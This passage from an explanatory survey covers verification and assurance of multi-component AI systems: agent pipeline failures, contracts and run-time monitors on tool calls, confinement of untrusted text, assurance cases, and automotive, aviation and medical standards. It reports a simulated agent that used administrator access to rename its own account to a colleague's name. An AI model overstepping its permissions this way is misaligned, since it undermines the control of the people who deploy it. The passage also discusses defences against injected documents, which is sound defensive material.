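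In 51% of incidents, the system kept running and passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job switched the model that converts documents into vectors for search, but not the one that converts queries. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days.

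Paul and Nandy then built a system with six components and introduced one fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure. They ran each case 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Returns a fallback response after repeated failures | A fault reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Scores an output before passing it on | Caught 73% of silent failures |
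| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and usage limits | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense for the request | Caught 81% of the errors that had passed format checks |
| Typed interface | Rejects messages with the wrong structure | Prevented 92% of integration failures |

A typed interface would not have caught the switched search model, because both versions output lists of 1,536 numbers by default. A quality gate probably would have, since the gate in the experiment required an average similarity of 0.62. The percentages come from one test system and cover only faults that the researchers designed from their own list, so they do not measure protection against other failures.

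The kinds of failure a study finds depend partly on where it collects its incidents. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, extracted 1,196 failures from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, and 397 failures from research papers. Failures of an outside tool or service made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of the cases from papers. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures had no counterpart in MAST. Developers may be more likely to report crashes than wrong answers that raise no error. Li and colleagues caution that the two collections do not measure how common each failure is in use.

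Ordinary software faults also distort studies of agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one benchmark system, the model supplier's content filter had rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels attributed four of these failures to the coordinating agent and the remaining 21 to other agents.

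### Checking messages between components

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks the limits on a language model by how firmly the surrounding program enforces them. The weakest appear only in the prompt, such as a sentence telling the agent in the deletion example to keep lawsuit records. With a stronger limit, a program inspects the output and rejects a script that would delete such a record. The strongest removes the ability to delete those records, for instance by running the script from an account that lacks permission.

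Engineers can place checks of the second kind at each hand-off. The message format could require a field for exceptions, but a planner that wrongly writes "none" there would still pass. Having ordinary code attach the user's original request to every message would be safer, because no model could then drop the lawsuit exception, although the checker could still overlook it.

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a commercial program that checks each hand-off against fixed business rules, such as a maximum discount, without using a language model. The tests covered 522 runs of six simulated workflows, many with planted errors. The program stopped 94 runs, but a later review found that 35 of these were false alarms caused by faults in the checks.

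Elina first reported improvements in all six workflows, partly because some scoring programs counted any early stop as a success. The corrected comparison excludes stops that reviewers could not trace to a real defect. In that comparison, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and hardly changed in the sixth. If the excluded stops are counted as failures, the checked system did worse than the unchecked one in four workflows, and the hospital workflow's 11.1% gain becomes a 60.8% loss.

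If the program and its configuration are correct, every message the program accepts has the required structure and satisfies the encoded rules. A false statement that breaks no rule still passes. For example, the help page's claim about end dates would pass unless somebody had written a rule that compares it with the database.

### Contracts for an agent's behaviour

A message check covers one hand-off, whereas a behavioural contract covers a whole sequence of actions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a contract with five parts: the user's authority and the evidence required, the requests covered, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading a run, and limits on operation. The contract allows more than one outcome because several sequences of tool calls may be right, and sometimes the right outcome is to refer the case to a person.

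*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the assumptions and guarantees described earlier to an agent's tool calls. The contract for a refund agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit.

Engineers cannot prove that a language model meets this contract by listing every sequence of calls it might produce, but they can put a monitor between the agent and its tools. If the monitor receives every call before it takes effect and blocks any that would break the rule, then no completed sequence of calls exceeds the refund limit while the assumption holds. This is true of any model, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the supplier replaces the model. But a wrong limit from the policy service would defeat the contract's purpose without breaking the contract. Blocking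 calls also cannot make an agent do something it has left undone, such as answering the customer.

Without such a monitor, a contract may hold only with some probability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) addresses how to combine probabilistic contracts for several agents without assuming that their failures are independent. The union bound is the simplest way to do this, but the result applies to the system's task only if the contracts together imply that the system performs the task correctly.

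### Statistical guarantees for retrieval and generation

Engineers can also measure how often a retriever finds what the next component needs. *Conformal prediction* turns such measurements into a guarantee without assuming anything about how the retriever works. Suppose people identify the passage needed to answer each of 99 sample questions, and engineers record each passage's rank in the retriever's list. They sort the 99 ranks from best to worst and find that the 90th is 12. From then on, they pass the top 12 passages to the language model.

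A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ordering. It therefore falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time, so the top 12 passages include the needed one with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over samples and new questions, so it may be lower for some topics. The 90% guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of question or an attacker chooses the questions.

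The same method can set how many candidate answers a language model must offer so that at least one is acceptable 90% of the time. Engineers must measure this on the retriever's real output, because answers based on hand-picked passages would violate Premise 2. By the union bound, the two stages then both succeed at least 80% of the time. Calibrating the whole pipeline on questions with known answers can give 90% directly, but engineers have to repeat the work after any change. The guarantee is only that the list contains an acceptable answer, so somebody still has to choose it.

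A single accuracy figure for a retrieval pipeline does not show which stage is weak. If 81% of final answers are right, retrieval and generation may each succeed in 90% of cases, or retrieval may succeed in 81% and generation in 100%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that diagnosing a multi-stage retrieval pipeline takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

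Average performance on ordinary questions does not show that a system is secure, because an attacker will look for text that makes the model fail. Some designs therefore restrict what the model can affect. For example, one model may see only the user's request and write a fixed plan of tool calls. A second model reads an untrusted web page but has no tools and can only fill in a value that the plan requires.

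If u is the user's request and d the untrusted document, the strictest version of this property is

actions(u, d) = actions(u, d′) for all d and d′.

In other words, changing the document cannot change the actions. An assistant that had to meet this condition could summarise a page but never act on its contents. Designers can relax the condition by letting the second model answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker can still make the answer false, but can choose among at most three courses of action, and engineers can check all three in advance. Ten such answers allow up to 59,049 combinations, and a free-text answer allows far too many possibilities to check.

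Permissions can protect a system even when an agent must act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 more turns for a reply. An account without permission to rename users would have prevented the renaming, but not the misdirected question and the wait that followed.

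An agent's permissions need to be analyzed together. Suppose one tool deletes records but refuses any marked as part of a lawsuit, and another tool edits the marks. Each works as specified, but an agent could remove the mark and then delete the record. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives conditions under which proofs about separate groups of tools combine into a proof about the whole system. Each proof has to cover what a tool does to its own part of the system and what happens to the other parts in the meantime. If the agent can act only through these tools, the combined guarantee holds whatever the agent computes or requests.

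This is the strongest of these guarantees, and like the Simplex architecture's, it does not depend on the unverified component. It covers only the effects that the designers have modelled, so a system that can never delete a lawsuit record may still delete a current customer's record.

### CLARA and the case for added checks

All these methods add something around a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. DARPA, the US military's research agency, considers this approach limited. DARPA's *CLARA* programme page states that the dominant industry practice is to "tack" reasoning tools onto a language model or similar system, and that the resulting systems typically have "weak assurance". CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit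 rules.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) defines assurance as the ability to check an output by automatic proof, together with an explanation that people can follow. The program DeepProbLog illustrates the idea. A neural network estimates which digits appear in images, and logical rules use those probabilities to calculate a result, such as the sum of two digits. Training uses errors in the result to adjust the network through the rules, so the two parts learn together.

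The programme has two phases, lasting 15 months and nine months. In the first, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. Outputs must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. Computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input size. In the second phase, teams must combine at least three kinds of component, and training time must meet the same polynomial limit. Proposals were due in April 2026, so the first phase cannot end before the middle of 2027.

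Computing time is a serious obstacle because a general probability model for 600 true-or-false statements needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. Grosof notes that if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the model needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, numbers. But errors in different parts of an AI system are often related, and a model that treats them as independent can produce a wrong probability even when the proof is valid. A proof's conclusion also depends on its inputs. If the network reads a 7 as a 1, the rules will produce the wrong sum even if they are applied correctly.

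Zheng and colleagues recommend the more practical approach of using large models as assistants with limited powers and checking their outputs independently wherever engineers can state exactly what counts as correct. Formal proofs then cover the smaller components and interfaces around the model, which existing tools can handle. Engineers can apply this approach now to models they did not train and cannot inspect.

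DARPA's criticism is strongest when a requirement concerns the quality of an answer, such as whether a help page is still accurate, because an external check covers only what somebody thought to specify. The criticism is weaker when the requirement limits what the system can do. For example, a database that blocks the deletion of lawsuit records gives firm protection, even though this check is external and uses no information about how the model reasons.

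## Assurance cases, standards and changes after approval

An *assurance case*, or safety case, combines different kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence may include a proof about one component, test results for another, a supplier's statement about a third and records from cars already on the road. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, is built around a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) contrasts this approach with traditional UL safety standards.

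### An argument for an emergency brake

For the braking car from the first section, the top claim might be that the car stops at least 1 metre short of a stationary vehicle in at least 98.9% of approaches on dry roads at up to 62 mph. Four sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In at least 99% of approaches, the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres | 299 test approaches without a larger error | The tests are a random sample of the approaches that drivers make |
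| The controller orders full braking once the estimate is 59.3 metres or less | Mathematical proof | The car runs the same program as the one in the proof |
| In at least 99.9% of stops, the brakes respond within 0.3 seconds and then slow the car by at least 8 m/s² | Supplier's statement and track measurements | The road is dry and the tyres are sound |
| If the other three hold during an approach, the car stops in time | The stopping-distance calculation | The other vehicle is stationary and comes into view beyond 59.3 metres |

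By the union bound, the first three sub-claims all hold in at least 99% + 99.9% − 100% = 98.9% of approaches. The detector tests give 95% confidence in this bound, provided the supplier's figure is true. A real brake would need much better figures, but the argument would have the same structure.

An assurance case should also record doubts that could defeat it. Suppose the engineers actually drove 310 approaches but left out 11 because the detector reported no vehicle, which left no estimate to compare with the true distance. The car would not have braked in those 11, so the detector failed in 3.5% of the tests. The first sub-claim therefore loses its support, and so does the top claim, although nothing is wrong with the controller, the brakes or the calculation.

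### Arguments that start from the conclusion

The people who write an assurance case know from the start what it has to conclude, and they often work for the company that wants to sell the system. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the experiment with 27 programs, and other critics argue that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The engineer who left out 11 approaches may sincerely have thought the tests were faulty, but might never have looked for faults in them if the approaches had succeeded.

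In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long flying record.

One response is to have other people examine the argument and the evidence. The National Academies recommend a verification and validation team that is separate from the designers and collects its own test data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement calls for caution, because the programmers who wrote the 27 programs made the same mistakes without ever discussing the task. Reviewers can also be careless. The independent adviser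 on the Nimrod's safety case supported its approval without properly checking the work.

Another reply is to let a computer check the logic. If engineers write the claims as exact statements, a proof checker can confirm that the sub-claims imply the top claim. ScenicProver generates assurance cases from contracts in this way. Such a check would reveal that nobody had set a limit on the brakes' delay, but not the 11 missing approaches, because the checker takes the test result as given. Its main benefit is that reviewers can spend their time on the evidence and the assumptions.

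UL 4600 includes lists of topics for safety case writers to consider, which are meant to prevent omissions. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive, and the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A safety case can therefore follow the standard and still overlook a hazard.

### What car standards ask

Car makers already had two general safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), these two are insufficient for highly automated cars, and UL 4600 and ISO 5083 supplement them by addressing the safety of the whole driving system.

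ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from errors in the vehicle's AI elements, mainly those that use machine learning.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. A vehicle-level safety analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The car's braking distance and the camera's frame rate then lead to three requirements for the detector. It must find a sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1% of frames.

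For the neural network itself, Hawkins replaces these with a minimum *mean average precision* of 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false reports and position errors, so it can stay the same while one of the three gets worse and another improves. Hawkins notes that engineers must justify why 0.90 is enough to meet all three requirements. Even if the network meets them, a false-report rate of just under 1% at ten frames a second could produce a false stop sign about every ten seconds, so a later component has to wait until the network reports the sign in several frames.

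The example also shows how easily engineers can accept evidence that a sceptical reviewer would question. The data must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign, and the listed levels of these six factors give 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, so it cannot include a real stop sign in every combination unless many combinations never occur. Synthetic images fill some of the gaps. The car is meant for Britain, but the photographs come from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because its performance is comparable and its images have the same resolution.

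ISO/PAS 8800 requires the component's developers to report its known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. In the example, the chosen network reaches the required score only up to a certain level of simulated haze, so those engineers might decide that the car must not drive itself in thicker fog. The car would then need a way to detect thick fog. The National Academies warn that such a detector is often a learned component with errors of its own. The assurance case therefore cannot simply assume that there is no thick fog, and must support that claim with evidence like any other sub-claim.

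### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. Training usually minimises average error, which sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones. The Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting a separate accuracy target for each, and requiring lower error rates where mistakes do more harm.

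They also found that the rest of the system has to allow for errors, because perception will never be perfect. For example, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down until it can. This requires each learned component to report its uncertainty accurately. When a component gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, the pedestrian should go to one of them in 99% of such cases.

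### Standards still in draft

ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 is meant to guide the verification and validation of AI systems in any industry. The committee's final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to a vote between July and September 2025 and returned to the committee in October. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) still listed it as a draft in January 2026.

The draft covers AI systems that are part of larger systems, and describes formal proof, simulation and statistical evaluation as complements to testing. It leaves the choice of method to the organisation. It explains in some detail how a program can prove a property of a single neural network or find a counterexample, but has no chapter on combining evidence about several components, which is what an integrator most needs.

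Europe's aviation rules for AI are also unfinished. The regulator, EASA (2026), published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) wrote in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends its earlier work to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August.

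For a learned component, EASA asks for evidence that the training data are representative and that the model works throughout its declared operating conditions. At system level, it asks how this evidence supports the aviation safety assessment and whether the people involved can realistically do what the design requires of them. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets these objectives without specifying how to meet them.

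### Who answers for parts from several suppliers

A supplier can take responsibility for its component meeting its contract. Only the *integrator*, the organisation that connects the components, can check that the contract's assumptions hold in the assembled system and that the contracts together imply the system requirement. For a car, the integrator is normally the manufacturer.

The law does not always follow this division. Under the European Union's AI Act, many duties fall on a system's "provider". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company can become the provider of a system it has changed. For instance, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it did not train the model.

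Responsibility is less clear when nobody sells the combined system. CERRE imagines a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk from surgery. The second uses this estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone, but errors can carry over from one to the next. CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility for the result. In engineering terms the hospital is the integrator, even if it has neither the vendors' test data nor the expertise to analyse their models.

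EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028.

### Retraining the detector

Premise 5 is that the parts and environment stay as they were when tested. If the carmaker retrains the braking system's detector on new images, an assurance case helps because it records which evidence depends on the detector.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
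| Proof about the controller | Still valid |
| Measurements of the brakes | Still valid |
| Stopping-distance calculation | Still valid if the new detector meets the 2-metre limit |
| The 299 test approaches | Repeat with new approaches |
| Rate at which camera and radar fail together | Measure again |
| Tests of a learned tracker that uses the detector's output | Repeat, unless they covered every output the contract allows |
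| Run-time guard that looks for patterns inside the network | Rebuild and test again |
| Simulated drives of the complete car | Repeat |

In most of these cases, engineers can use the detector's contract to decide what to recheck. If the new detector meets the old contract under the same conditions, every conclusion they derived from the contract alone still holds. If it can guarantee only 3 metres, they must raise the controller's threshold from 59.3 to 60.3 metres and check whether the earlier braking causes more false alarms. Results from tests that used the old detector's actual outputs may not hold in either case, since even a better detector can make a learned component after it perform worse.

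Repeating the 299 approaches gives weaker evidence if the engineers train several new detectors and keep one that passes. A detector that breaks the limit in 1% of approaches has a 5% chance of passing. If five detectors each break the limit that often, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%. The engineers should therefore choose a detector first and then test it on approaches they did not use to choose it.

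### Changes on the road

The environment can also change while the system stays the same. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of automated cars. Developers have tested them mostly among human drivers, but they will increasingly meet one another. The National Academies recommend a permanent cycle in which the system detects unfamiliar objects, and engineers collect data about them, retrain the perception components and, if necessary, change how the vehicle responds. A 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and reapproving a system after retraining.

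Engineers can find problems sooner if they monitor the sub-claims instead of waiting for crashes. Suppose 10,000 cars each approach a stationary vehicle once a day. If the share of approaches with a distance error above 2 metres rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, the daily count rises from about 50 to about 150, which engineers would notice at once. They can measure many of these errors afterwards by comparing the original distance estimate with a later close-range reading plus the distance driven in between. This method misses vehicles that the sensors never detected, which engineers may learn about only when a driver brakes or the car crashes.

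### Updates approved in advance

Requiring a full new approval for every update would be slow and could discourage companies from correcting known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes changes before they are made. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's final guidance on these plans calls for test and update procedures for each change and an assessment of its effect on safety and effectiveness. BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that manufacturers who follow the plan can then make some changes without further authorisation.

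The AI Act has a similar arrangement. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system triggers new duties, but a change foreseen in the original assessment will often not count as one. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how many future changes to include in that assessment. Some common updates are hard to classify, such as replacing the language model in a recruiting tool with a newer version.

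Such a plan can cover changes to one product but miss their effects on others. In CERRE's hospital, the vendor of the surgical risk model retrains it on more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people, and the vendor's plan covers this update. But a given risk score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the anaesthesia and alarm systems may receive inputs outside the range for which their vendors validated them.

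Suppose the alarm system monitors patients more closely when their estimated risk is above 5%. The update correctly lowers one elderly patient's estimate from 6% to 4%, and the alarm system switches to looser limits. Its vendor had tested those limits only on patients the old model rated as low-risk. Checking the update against a contract that requires only a percentage from the risk model would not reveal the problem. The hospital would need advance notice of the update and a chance to test all four systems together before installing it.
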